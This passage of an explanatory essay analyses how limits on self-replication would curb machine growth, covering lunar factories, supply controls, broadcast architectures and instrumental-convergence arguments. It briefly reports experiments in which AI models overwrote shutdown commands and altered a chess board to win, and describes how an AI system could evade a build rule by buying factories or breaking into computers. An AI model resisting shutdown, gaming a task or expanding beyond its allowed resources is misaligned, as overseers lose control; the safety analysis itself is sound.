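Engineers worked out similar limits around 1980, though for other purposes. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, outlined several growth options for self-replicating factories in *Self-replicating systems* (1980). In a later mathematical paper, Darbro and von Tiesenhausen (1983), in *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, compared three of them. Each factory builds two copies of itself and then turns to making useful products. The counts for six time intervals are theirs, and those for sixty follow from their formulas:

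| How the factories replicate | After 6 intervals | After 60 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Each builds two copies at the same time | 127 | about 2 × 10^18 |
| Each builds two copies, one after the other | 33 | about 6.6 × 10^12 |
| Same as above, but for no more than three generations | 15 | 15 |

When each factory builds two copies, one after the other, the number of new factories in each interval is the sum of the numbers in the previous two intervals. These are the Fibonacci numbers, which grow exponentially, so a limit on copies per factory does not stop runaway growth unless the number of generations is also limited. If machines can build only lower-level machines but any number of them, the population grows only polynomially, but the growth can continue forever. Combining the lower-level rule with a limit on products per machine fixes the total number of machines.

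Darbro and von Tiesenhausen give that total as (n^(m+1) − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of copies each factory makes and m is the number of generations. This is the same as the formula for b products and k levels. If each factory makes four copies, there are 21 factories after two generations and 85 after three. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen also showed that the population is complete after mn intervals if each factory makes its copies one at a time. By the same reasoning, the 1,111,111 machines in the earlier example would take sixty building times, or five years at one product a month.

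They chose these limits to protect quality, not out of fear of runaway growth, because a defective copy becomes more likely with each replication. They limited generations as well as copies because factories in the oldest branches would otherwise go through more generations of copying than necessary. Their work supports the arithmetic of the lower-level rule, but it does not show whether a real factory would keep to its limit.

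Freitas and Merkle illustrate the effect of limiting how many copies each machine builds with a replicator that builds two copies per cycle. After one cycle there are three machines. If the original then stops, its two copies build two each, and the total after two cycles is 7. If the original continues, it adds two more, and the total is 9. After n cycles, the total is 2^(n+1) − 1 if every machine stops after one cycle of building and 3^n if none stop. The gap widens quickly, but both totals grow exponentially.

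*Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* (Valdes and Freitas, 1980) applied limits of this kind to space probes. Each probe would explore one star, build m more probes and send them on, and the line would stop after G generations. The design fixes m and G, so one launch leads to exactly 1 + m + m² + … + m^G probes. The aim was to match the number of probes to the number of stars and avoid building unneeded ones.

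They compared this plan with probes that cannot reproduce and that people build at home one after another, which amounts to a rule with one level below the top. They assumed that a simple probe takes 10 years to build and a reproducing one 100, and that a reproducing probe needs another 500 years to set up its factory at each star. For fewer than about a thousand stars, the simple probes returned results sooner. Reproducing probes were faster on larger missions, and beyond about a million stars no version of the simple probe could match them, even one that kept visiting new stars indefinitely. These thresholds depend on guesses about technology that nobody has built, so they are less reliable than the general point that linear growth can be faster than exponential growth for a while if the non-replicating machines are quicker to make.

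### The lunar factories

Alex Ellery has proposed landing one self-replicating factory on the Moon and letting it multiply using local materials. Ellery's *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* gives the population after n generations as (1 + x)^n, where x is the number of offspring per factory in each generation. With two offspring, there would be 1,594,323 factories after 13 generations. The formula assumes that every factory keeps building. If each stopped after its first two copies, there would be only 16,383.

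In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben estimate about 2 million factories for the same case. They add up the totals for all 13 generations to get 2,391,483. But each total already includes the factories from earlier generations, so the sum counts many of them more than once, and about 1.6 million is the more accurate figure. They describe this growth as both the attraction and the danger of self-replication, and they call uncontrolled population growth a large-scale version of grey goo.

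In *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread*, a lecture for NASA, Ellery (2021) gave each factory a mass of 10 tonnes and a building time of six months, and expected more than 1.5 million factories, or about 16 million tonnes of machinery, within six and a half years. Each factory would have to finish two copies every six months to reach that number, but Freitas and Merkle point out that two copies normally take twice as long as one at a constant rate of production. If each factory could build only one copy every six months, there would be 8,192 factories after six and a half years and more than a million after ten.

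Under the lower-level rule, population growth depends mainly on the number of levels. When machines build two products per cycle, generation j has (n choose j) × 2^j machines after n cycles. With Ellery's schedule and three levels below the top, the total after 13 cycles is 2,627, and most of these machines cannot build anything. With 13 levels below the top, there is a level for every new generation in Ellery's plan, so the rule has no effect and the total is the full 1,594,323. Even in a fourteenth cycle, the rule would prevent only 16,384 of nearly 4.8 million machines.

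A generation cap, which lets machines copy themselves for a set number of generations, follows the same arithmetic as the rule that robots may build only lower-level machines. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) models such a cap on the human cell, which can divide only about 50 times. Fifty doublings would still produce about 10^15 cells from one. A cap can therefore keep a population finite but still let it grow far too large for its environment.

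### Limits that need no rule

Exponential growth rarely lasts long, even when nobody restricts it. According to Freitas and Merkle, it requires plentiful materials, energy and information, somewhere to put the waste, room for the machines to spread, and few losses from wear, predators or outside interference. Losing any of these can slow growth to a polynomial rate or stop it.

Identical factories on a flat surface quickly run out of room if each builds its copies in the spaces next to it. The ground plans that fit together are triangles, squares and hexagons. Doubling stops after three generations for triangles, four for squares and five for hexagons, because a factory with neighbours on every side has nowhere to put another copy. After that, only the factories at the edge can replicate. The edge grows with the square root of the area, so the total grows with the square of time. For one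 arrangement of squares, Freitas and Merkle give the total after n cycles as 2n² − 6n + 8. This is 16 after four cycles, the same as with doubling, but only 688 after twenty, when doubling would give more than a million.

Machines that can travel postpone this limit by starting new colonies far apart. In one design that Freitas and Merkle describe, an electromagnetic gun would fire each new lunar factory, packed in an iron casing, to a distant part of the Moon. Exponential growth then continues until the colonies begin to fill the ground between them.

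Travel speed also limits population growth in space. Probes that spread outwards at speed V can reach only the sites within a radius of Vt after time t, so the number of reachable sites grows with the cube of time. Valdes and Freitas assumed a speed of one tenth of the speed of light and about 4.3 suitable stars per 10,000 cubic light-years. On those figures, about 1.8 million stars are within reach after 10,000 years, which is enough for a population that doubles every 500 years. After 20,000 years, the same doubling would require a trillion probes, but only about 14 million stars would be within reach.

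Some chemical replicators also grow more slowly than exponentially. Freitas and Merkle describe molecules in artificial systems whose growth rate is proportional to the square root of their concentration rather than the concentration itself. The number of molecules therefore rises with the square of time, even when raw material is plentiful.

In the long run, these limits can restrict growth more than the lower-level rule does. A rule with three levels below the top allows cubic growth, while factories spreading across a surface from one site grow only quadratically. The rule would matter earlier, while there is still empty ground and the population could otherwise keep doubling.

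Shortages also take effect late. Population biologists often describe their effect with the logistic equation, dN/dt = RN(1 − N/K), where N is the population, R is the unrestricted growth rate, and K is the largest population the surroundings can support. When the population reaches half of K, each machine still builds at half its original rate, and growth stops only when the population reaches K.

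## Taking resources without self-replication

The lower-level rule restricts only growth in the number of machines. It does not limit the resources each machine uses, such as the ore a digger removes or the electricity a factory draws. Nor does it limit the resources the whole system controls, which may include land, money and equipment that its machines did not build. Testing the argument's conclusion, that machines which cannot multiply without limit will leave people the resources they need, therefore requires considering all three quantities separately.

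### One factory and its diggers

Suppose a factory builds 100 diggers a month, and each digger removes 10,000 tonnes of ore a month and builds nothing. The factory obeys the rule, with the diggers one level below it. If nothing wears out, there are 12,000 diggers after ten years. The number of diggers grows linearly, but the total ore removed grows with the square of time because more diggers are at work each month. After ten years, the total is 10,000 × 100 × 120²/2, or 7.2 billion tonnes.

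Wear slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If a digger lasts a year on average, the population levels off at 1,200. Those diggers remove 12 million tonnes a month for as long as the factory runs, so they can eventually empty a deposit of any size.

Machines could reach all of the Earth's air with only one level below the top, if they were small and fast enough. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, describes a fleet of 4.4 × 10^22 flying robots that cannot replicate and would filter hostile replicators out of the air. Each robot is about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Together they weigh 88,000 tonnes, and they could drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere in about a day. Freitas also cites Drexler's estimate that a molecular factory could make its own mass of products in about a thousand seconds.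 At that speed, a one-tonne factory that never copied itself could build the fleet in under three years, and a thousand-tonne factory could build it in about a day. Nobody has built such a factory, and this fleet would protect living things rather than consume them.

Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" is an early example of this worry. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, the survivors of a war have no way to tell the factories that it has ended, so the factories keep sending out search teams for raw materials. Freitas and Merkle classify the factory network as replicating, so the story is not a pure case of taking resources without replication, but the search teams would strip the land even if the factories did not copy themselves.

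### Why an AI system might seek resources

Dick's factories carry out a fixed program, but a more capable system might seek resources that nobody told it to collect. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He explained why in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects them to operate unless something in the design counteracts them.

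Omohundro treats copying as a form of self-protection, since losing one copy matters less when others are running. He discusses the drive to acquire resources separately, arguing that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. For example, a chess robot that could never build anything would still play better on a faster computer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a general form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a very limited goal may give an agent a reason to want more resources. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check repeatedly that it really made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it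 valued more.

Self-replication does make resources easier to acquire. Bostrom points out that one successful self-reproducing space probe could begin the colonisation of much of the observable universe, so further resources would be worth acquiring even if they added little. He adds that agents without an easy way to expand may not find expansion worthwhile, and that rivals may already hold the resources. The lower-level rule would make expansion harder by forbidding such probes. That could deter an agent with little use for more resources, unless it had another easy way to get them.

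Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usefulness of resources does not show that agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

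Those who accept the catastrophic conclusion often reply that training can produce goals nobody intended. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. He answers that such examples often involve very simple systems, and that broader training makes such errors less likely. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model may answer a question one way and act differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

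Some experiments do examine how AI models behave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", describes one in which models sometimes overwrote a command to shut down, even when explicitly told not to. In another, models playing chess against a powerful program occasionally altered the board in their own favour. Researchers use such behaviour as a proxy for power-seeking, although it shows models breaking constraints, not accumulating resources.

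In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis mathematically. He assumes an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own goals, and he draws those goals at random to represent our ignorance of them. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power unless we know what it wants. For example, a mine and a computing centre give their owner different kinds of power, and the thesis may not predict which one an agent would choose. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A regulator could therefore learn little from it about a mining robot, but more about a system that could soon control most of an economy. The thesis also has exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible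 (LessWrong Wiki, *Basic AI drives*).

Thorstad's and Tarsney's points apply equally to agents that can copy themselves and agents that cannot. If Thorstad is right, the leading arguments do not show that many agents would try to seize the world's resources, but it does not follow that agents would refrain. If some would try, the lower-level rule would not remove their motive. The factory with its diggers could exhaust a deposit without any such motive, simply because nobody switched it off.

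### Expanding without building

Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to take resources from others. A machine can use any of them without building anything.

Suppose an AI system runs one factory and sells its products. It buys a second factory with the profits, then a third. The system has built nothing at or above its own level, and the build graph has no new arrows. If it earns 20% a year and reinvests everything, its holdings double in just under four years and keep doubling as long as there are factories to buy. People can build those factories, because the rule restricts only what robots build. The system could also hire engineers, and it could rent computers or break into them.

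Treating an order for a machine as building it could close part of this gap. An assembler that paid a workshop to make another assembler would then break the rule, but the rule would still allow it to buy an existing factory. Taking over a computer would count as replication if the system ran a copy of itself there and the rule covered software, but not if it used the computer only for calculations.

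Omohundro reasons from an agent's goals and does not report a case of an AI system expanding in this way. Human industry, however, shows that resource use can grow exponentially when people build more machines, even if no machine copies itself. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in 1961 that, at the growth rate of the time, the heat from human energy use would be comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years. This heat is still a negligible cause of global warming compared with carbon emissions. An AI system that could pay people to build machines could expand its resource use in the same way as human industry.

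### Where replication matters most

Replication makes the greatest difference when machines can feed on something available almost everywhere. In his paper on global ecophagy, Freitas calculates how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. He estimates that the smallest machine able to digest every kind of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. The world's living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of such machines. If nothing slowed them down, one replicator's descendants could reach that mass in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

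A thousand-tonne factory that made its own mass in non-replicating products every thousand seconds would need about 38,000 years to produce as much.

Travel would slow the replicators. Replicators released in one place and drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need more than three weeks to reach the far side of the Earth. Freitas notes that somebody could avoid most of this delay by releasing them at many sites. With a million evenly spaced sites, they could cover the gaps between them in about 40 minutes.

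Waste heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumes that the machines release about 100 million joules for every kilogram they build. At full speed they would soon boil or burn the living matter they feed on. To keep the Earth's average temperature at or below 27°C, they would have to slow down once they together weighed about 5 × 10^10 kg, or 0.001% of the mass of living things. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months. If the machines added about 4°C to global warming, which Freitas puts near the threshold for immediate detection, consuming the biosphere would take about 20 months. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to find, so he recommends continuous infrared surveillance from satellites.

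McCluskey (2000), in the mailing-list reply *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, points out that replicators could kill living things without converting all their matter into machines. If they converted a tenth of the living matter nearby and stored the rest, the destruction could spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's heat limit suggests. McCluskey also doubts that early detection would be enough, since it has not prevented major harm from AIDS or wildfires. His objections make the 20 months an unreliable warning period, although machines doing the same work would still give off the same heat.

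Freitas describes a malicious attack in which machines first replicate as stealthily as possible, then stop replicating and start destroying. The lower-level rule would forbid this replication. It would still allow a factory to make the same destructive machines, but the factory would need much longer to make as many.

### Replication as a measure of risk

The Foresight Institute post that rejects replication as a test of risk compares two versions of a desktop factory. Machine 1 takes in canisters of acetylene, makes tiny building blocks from the gas, and assembles the blocks into products. Machine 2 starts with cassettes of finished blocks and does only the assembly, perhaps a tenth of what machine 1 does. Both can make the same range of products, but designing machine 2 to copy itself would be fairly easy, while a self-copying machine 1 might need a hundred times as much machinery.

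A self-copying machine 2 can multiply only while somebody provides cassettes, so the danger it poses depends on who controls its supplies. If all the blocks come from one machine 1, which cannot be copied, the number of machine 2s can grow at most linearly in the long run. The lower-level rule would still allow machine 1 to keep making blocks, machine 2s and everything else. The post is therefore right that the more useful machine to steal could pass a test meant to catch self-replicating machines.

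But nobody controls the supply of leaves and soil to Freitas's replicators. For a machine that can get what it needs from them, the ability to copy itself is a very good measure of the danger. The post's conclusion holds for factories that depend on purchased supplies, but not for machines that can gather their own.

Supporters of the rule can also reply that slower growth gives people time to notice and intervene. Freitas considers airborne replicators that run on sunlight and take carbon from the air. Starting from one machine, they could shade the whole Earth in two days, going from 1% of the necessary number to all of it in the last three and a half hours. If a thousand-tonne factory instead made non-replicating versions of these machines, again producing its own mass every thousand seconds, it would reach 1% after six weeks but need almost 12 years to finish. A population that grows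 with the cube of time, as one with three levels below the top eventually does, takes nearly four fifths of the total time to go from 1% to 100%.

Machines that cannot replicate would also be easier to stop, because shutting down their only factory would end their growth. With replicators, people would have to disable every one, since a single survivor could start the growth again. Defensive robots could follow the rule too. Freitas calculated that if a defensive robot can disable a replicator in a tenth of the time the replicator takes to copy itself, non-replicating defenders with a tenth of the replicators' mass can hold the replicator population steady.

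This reply is strong against a visible factory but weaker against a system that expands by buying, because purchases give off no unusual heat and a system acquiring mines may look like any other investor. Time also helps only if people are able and willing to act, and by Omohundro's argument a capable system may have reason to resist being turned off.

### Limits on energy, materials, territory and output

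Protecting resources requires limits on the resources themselves, and the lower-level rule can contribute to such limits. In the earlier example, with six levels below the top, the rule and a limit of ten products per machine hold the total to 1,111,111 machines. If no machine may draw more than 10 kilowatts, together they cannot draw more than about 11 gigawatts. But this calculation covers only machines that the system built. A limit on the whole system must also count what it buys, rents or takes over.

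| Limit | What it must cover | Why a narrower limit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | All the power the system uses, including at rented sites | With a limit per machine, total use rises with the number of machines |
| Materials | The total amount taken over the years | 1,200 diggers working at a steady rate can still empty a deposit |
| Territory | The combined area of all sites | In "Autofac", each factory keeps to its own area, but the network has no boundary |
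| Output | The number of products and how long each one works | A monthly quota lets a factory go on producing forever |

Inspectors could check an energy limit from outside by measuring heat, since nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) uses the Earth's energy balance to derive a limit on the total mass of active nanorobots, and heat constrains robots that cannot replicate just as much. He puts human energy use in 1998 at about 1.2 × 10^13 watts, less than a ten-thousandth of the solar power reaching the Earth. But a planet-wide energy limit would not protect a particular forest or a scarce mineral, which machines could use up with very little power.

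Limits on materials would have to differ by resource. Freitas estimates that natural regrowth can replace somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year, so a cautious limit would keep all harvesting, by people and machines together, below 0.4% a year. Ore does not grow back, and mining at any steady rate eventually exhausts it, so the limit has to be on the total amount mined.

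The Foresight Guidelines, safety principles for molecular nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped draft, suggest designing machines with programmed termination dates and dependence on a single artificial fuel. Both limits would also work for diggers that build nothing. A digger that removes 10,000 tonnes a month and stops after a year can take no more than 120,000 tonnes, and whoever supplies the fuel can limit how much work all the diggers do. But a system could avoid both limits by buying ordinary diggers from somebody else.

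## Withholding parts and instructions

A supplier can limit how much work a machine does by withholding fuel, and what it builds by withholding parts or plans. These limits hold even if the machine's software is faulty or has been altered. An assembler with such software may try to build another assembler, but it will fail if it lacks a necessary tool, part or plan.

*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery to build a device like itself and the instructions for doing so, with the means to interpret them. A machine that lacks either one cannot reproduce on its own. It may still reproduce with outside help, so each method of withholding depends on who controls that help.

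### Central production

Freitas and Merkle recommend keeping replicators inside a controlled factory and letting only their simpler products out. A medical robot, for example, would leave the factory, do its work in a patient's body and then leave the body. Without the equipment for copying itself, it could be smaller and more efficient than a self-replicating robot that did the same job.

These products obey the lower-level rule, but the replicators inside the factory do not. In 2004, Phoenix and Drexler proposed a factory without replicators, which comes closer to the rule. As Jacobstein describes it, small tools, each fixed in place and designed for one job, would make tiny blocks, and larger tools would join the blocks into bigger and bigger parts until the product was finished. He compares a tool removed from this system to "a light bulb pulled from its socket".

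The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, lists five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine in one small package: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying and reading a full set of blueprints, breaking down random chemicals into usable feedstock, and building from that feedstock. The tools in a molecular factory have only the last of these capabilities.

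A factory that can make a wide enough range of products may be able to make every part of a second factory, even if none of its tools could do so alone. The lower-level rule would therefore require people to leave out some of the tools or plans for making factories, and to build new factories themselves.

Shutting the factory down stops new production, but products already outside keep working until they wear out. The method fails if somebody steals the factory or uses it to make something dangerous, and Jacobstein thinks the products are the main risk of such manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle concede that safe factories do not prevent anyone from building a dangerous replicator elsewhere.

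### EvoSphere

Central production can also control robots whose designs nobody chose in advance. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where Eiben works, have been developing EvoSphere, a facility in which physical robots reproduce, evolve and learn. According to Open Access Government's *Robot evolution* (2022), a production centre builds each new robot from a specification that combines those of its two parents. The robot then learns in a training centre before it joins the mature robots in an arena.

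Ellery and Eiben explain that the specifications may combine without restriction, but only the production centre can turn them into bodies. If an undesirable variant appears, the human operators can shut the centre down, which stops both reproduction and evolution. Existing robots continue to operate.

If level means physical building ability, EvoSphere can follow the lower-level rule. The centre is at level 1, and the robots are at level 0 because they contribute specifications but build nothing. But evolution might produce a robot with a gripper good enough to assemble other robots, so the centre's operators would have to work out what each new design could build before making it.

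Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, warn that the adaptivity, randomness and complexity of evolving systems severely weaken human control. A robot-evolution researcher quoted by ZME Science (2022) still considers centralized reproduction, with a human overseer and a kill switch, the most obvious and effective solution. She also recommends monitoring the evolved robots continually and limiting the materials available for making new ones.

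### Withheld parts

A machine with all the necessary tools and plans still cannot copy itself if it lacks a part. Freitas and Merkle describe a demonstration that NASA researchers proposed around 1980. Robot 1 would start with a depot containing the parts for two more robots. In less than an hour, it would assemble Robot 2 from about two dozen ready-made units, copy its own software onto a blank diskette, insert it into Robot 2 and press the start button. Robot 2 would then build Robot 3. Robot 3 would have the same tools and software, but it could not build a fourth robot because the depot would be empty.

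The empty depot limits replication but does not enforce the rule that robots build only lower-level machines, since Robots 1 and 2 both build machines of their own level. If every machine needs a withheld part, supplying that part at a steady rate allows the number of machines to grow at most linearly, as with the desktop factories that run on cassettes.

To enforce the rule, the supplier has to withhold a part that higher-level machines need but lower-level machines do not. If diggers on the mining site could run on simple timers, controllers would be such a part. People could then deliver timers but no controllers, and the assemblers could build only diggers.

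Designers can withhold parts and instructions at the same time. In exponential assembly, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, and their number doubles at each step until the surfaces are full. The arms need parts made by lithography, the patterning process used for microchips, as well as power and control signals from outside. Freitas and Merkle call this system very "inherently safe", meaning that it could not evolve or compete with living things for resources, even though the arms do build their equals.

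### Supply controls on the Moon

Ellery and Eiben worked out supply controls in detail for their proposed lunar factories. They compare their approach to the Royal Navy's layered air defences, in which one system can stop an attack that has got past another. They reject the most aggressive layer, making all the replicators in a central plant, as impractical because it would remove most of the productivity that makes self-replication attractive. Their plan relies mainly on two supplies that people could cut off, along with error-correcting blueprints.

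One of the supplies is common salt. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, so the factories would depend on salt from Earth. The other is a group of metals and related elements (tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium) that the factories would get from asteroid material at the Moon's south pole. Ellery and Eiben list the kinds of production that would stop without each supply:

| Supply | Where people control it | What the factories could no longer make |
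|---|---|---|
| Sodium and chlorine | Earth | Aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets, light-sensitive elements, clear glass, piezoelectric sensors, silicone plastics and oils, drilling mud, binder for lunar soil, and replacement electrodes and electrolyte for extracting metals |
| Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium | The lunar south pole | Ferrite magnets, tool steel, the alloys permalloy and kovar, vacuum-tube cathodes and light-sensitive elements |

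Salt matters because it is the starting point for several other chemicals. The factories would use it to make hydrochloric acid, which would extract aluminium compounds from the lunar mineral anorthite. The aluminium would go into magnets for electric motors. Salt would also provide calcium chloride, the electrolyte in a process that removes oxygen from metal ores.

The factories need the south pole supply to make their electronics. Ellery and Eiben plan to use vacuum tubes instead of microchips because the tubes need only a few materials. A tungsten cathode gives off electrons, a nickel anode attracts them, and a nickel grid controls the flow. The wiring is kovar, an alloy that contains nickel and cobalt. Without these metals, a factory could not make the tubes or the circuits that control a new machine.

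If the salt were cut off, an existing factory could keep running on what it already had until losses used it up, because some reactions in Ellery and Eiben's plan give back hydrochloric acid and another turns potassium chloride back into sodium chloride. A new factory would need its own stock of salt, so replication would probably stop before production did.

Neither control can stop a factory from copying itself while still letting it make diggers. A factory with both supplies can copy itself, and a factory without them cannot make the diggers' motors. To allow new diggers but not new factories, people would have to withhold something that only a factory contains.

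Ellery and Eiben point out that central supply hubs become traffic bottlenecks as the number of factories grows. Extra hubs would relieve the traffic, but people would have more sites to guard. Ellery and Eiben also note that the salt control is specific to the Moon and would not be possible on Mars.

The controls are also untested, because nobody has built the factory. When Ellery and Eiben described the plan, they had nearly finished their work on 3D-printed motors but had not yet managed to print a vacuum tube.

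### Broadcast architecture

Von Neumann's constructor can build only what its description specifies, so people can limit its products by withholding descriptions. In a broadcast architecture, a central computer stores the plans and transmits instructions to many simple constructors, which never hold a full plan. Freitas and Merkle discuss an early design by Merkle in which a constructor could barely follow an instruction such as moving its arm one nanometre to the left. The instructions would arrive as sound waves, and a chemical fuel would power the constructor.

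Freitas and Merkle point out that living cells have a similar arrangement. A cell's nucleus stores the DNA and sends out messenger molecules, and up to ten million ribosomes follow these messages to build proteins. If something blocks all the messages, the cell stops making proteins and cannot replicate. In one experiment that Freitas and Merkle cite, blocking a single type of messenger reduced production of its protein by 98%.

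When the transmitter stops, building should stop too. Sitaker imagines a person hitting a red emergency button. This works only if constructors are designed to do nothing without a signal. Freitas and Merkle cite a rule from BattleBots, a televised robot combat competition, that a robot's motion and weapons systems must lose power within one second after the remote control stops transmitting.

Broadcasting alone does not enforce the lower-level rule. Freitas and Merkle chose this architecture for a molecular assembler whose constructors replicate, though only when instructed. The rule would hold if the central computer had plans for simpler products but none for constructors. An inspector could then check one collection of plans instead of millions of machines. But if somebody added a plan for a constructor, every constructor could receive it at once.

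Broadcasting instructions also fails as a safeguard if a constructor can record them and replay them later. Engineers originally proposed broadcasting partly to save the space needed to store plans. Sitaker observes that this concern may seem quaint now that the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, has a gigabyte of memory. Designers who rely on broadcasting for safety would have to leave out memory they could easily include.

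Someone could also build a second transmitter and take control of the constructors. Encryption makes this harder, because a constructor can ignore any message not encrypted with the right key. Dyson, whose comments Freitas and Merkle quote, found encryption the most interesting idea in the Foresight Guidelines. He compared such hijacking to viruses taking over the machinery of living cells, and wondered whether cells had evolved encryption too.

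### A step that only a person can perform

People can also keep one step of the building process for themselves. Sitaker suggests that a person could shovel rock into the machine that turns it into robots, carry finished parts from one robot to another, or fit a fuse in each finished robot. If the person stops, no new robots start working. The person's speed also limits the growth rate. Someone who fits one fuse a minute for eight hours a day can activate at most 480 robots a day, no matter how many robots are building more.

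This step enforces the lower-level rule only if the person refuses to activate machines at forbidden levels. A person handling one fuse a minute would have little time to examine each robot. It would be safer to use different fuses for different types of robot, so that a digger's fuse could not activate an assembler.

A robot may also be able to perform the step, which in the NASA example is only pushing in a fuse. The person therefore needs to control something that the robots cannot get, such as the fuses or a secret code. Even then, finished robots could accumulate while they wait for activation, and anyone who stole a box of fuses might be able to start thousands of them quickly.

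Evan Malone, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, asks whether a factory in which people carry out an AI's commands is more or less self-replicating than one in which people command robots. His question exposes another weakness. If workers fit fuses whenever a computer tells them to, they slow replication but do not decide whether it happens.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute included many of these methods in its voluntary guidelines, which grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The guidelines most relevant to the lower-level rule are:

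| Guideline | Effect on building |
|---|---|
| Replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment | Limits where they replicate |
| Designs should limit proliferation and make replicating systems traceable | Limits replication and helps inspectors find copies |
| Replication systems should generate audit trails | Records replication but does not prevent it |
| Devices should depend on an artificial fuel or on artificial "vitamins" | Limits replication, and can enforce the rule if only machines at forbidden levels need the missing part |
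| Devices should depend on broadcasts to replicate | Limits replication, and can enforce the rule if nobody broadcasts plans for equals or superiors |
| Control signals should run through the whole device, so that its subassemblies do not work independently | Makes it harder to reuse pieces of a machine |
| Devices should have termination dates | Limits how long each machine can build |
| Developers should encrypt instruction sets | Makes plans harder to steal or misuse |
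| Only responsible actors should have the means to develop molecular manufacturing, but access to safe products may be open | Restricts people, not machines |

None of these guidelines, as written, enforces the lower-level rule, because all of them allow replication under suitable controls. The guidelines on vitamins and broadcasts could enforce it if people withheld the right parts and plans. The guideline on access similarly distinguishes products from the means of producing them, but under it a responsible company could still let its factories copy themselves.

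Jacobstein later revised the guidelines and added one based on a paper in which Phoenix and Drexler proposed a hierarchy of machine tools in place of general-purpose replicators. Their proposal is closer to the lower-level rule, though a hierarchy of tools could still be part of a factory that builds other factories. Jacobstein also admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

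### How much of a robot can robots make?

Laboratory robots can already assemble similar robots, but they start from parts that are difficult to make. Amira Abdel-Rahman, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), builds robots that look and move like large inchworms from small modules that connect with magnets. According to Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, a computer program calculates how many robots a job needs and assigns each one to work on the structure, build a copy of itself or build a bigger robot. Building a copy would break the lower-level rule, and building a bigger robot probably would too.

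No person has to control this process, but somebody has to make the modules beforehand. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, told Science News Explores that runaway replication would therefore not be a problem with these robots. He thinks future robots might get around this limitation by making their own parts from materials that other robots have collected.

Other systems similarly depend on outside parts. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory planned a "birth clinic" that would 3D-print small mobile robots for a project on robot evolution. Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution from cradle to grave* explains that the machine would pick up ready-made electronics, sensors and actuators, which the researchers call the robot's organs, and print hot plastic around them.

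| System | What the machines do | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| LEGO robots at Johns Hopkins University, 2002 | Assemble a similar robot | Four complex parts |
| RepRap 3D printers | Print parts in plastic | The hot nozzle, among other things |
| Bristol birth clinic | Prints a body and inserts the organs | Electronics, sensors and actuators |
| MIT inchworm robots, 2022 | Join modules into copies or bigger robots | The modules |

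The RepRap's nozzle is one part that is difficult to replace. Sitaker explains that it has to stay solid at temperatures that melt the plastic, so the printer cannot make it from that plastic. Chips are even harder to make, and neither the MIT robots nor the Bristol machine was designed to make its own electronics.

These examples date from 2023 or earlier, and later robots may make more of their own parts. Even if they do not, the missing parts are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because chips and motors are on general sale. A robot's owner, or a system with money to spend, can order as many as it needs. Withholding these parts would work as a safeguard only if somebody controlled their sale.

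### Substitution, stockpiles and salvage

Machines may be able to replace a withheld part with something else. Ellery and Eiben's vacuum tubes, for example, would let a lunar factory do without microchips. An ordinary computer made from these bulky tubes would be very large, so Ellery and Eiben plan to print simple neural networks (circuits loosely modelled on nerve cells), each designed for one task. They demonstrated the idea with two artificial neurons that steered a small robot around obstacles. If a regulator withheld only chips, machines might be able to manage with much cruder electronics.

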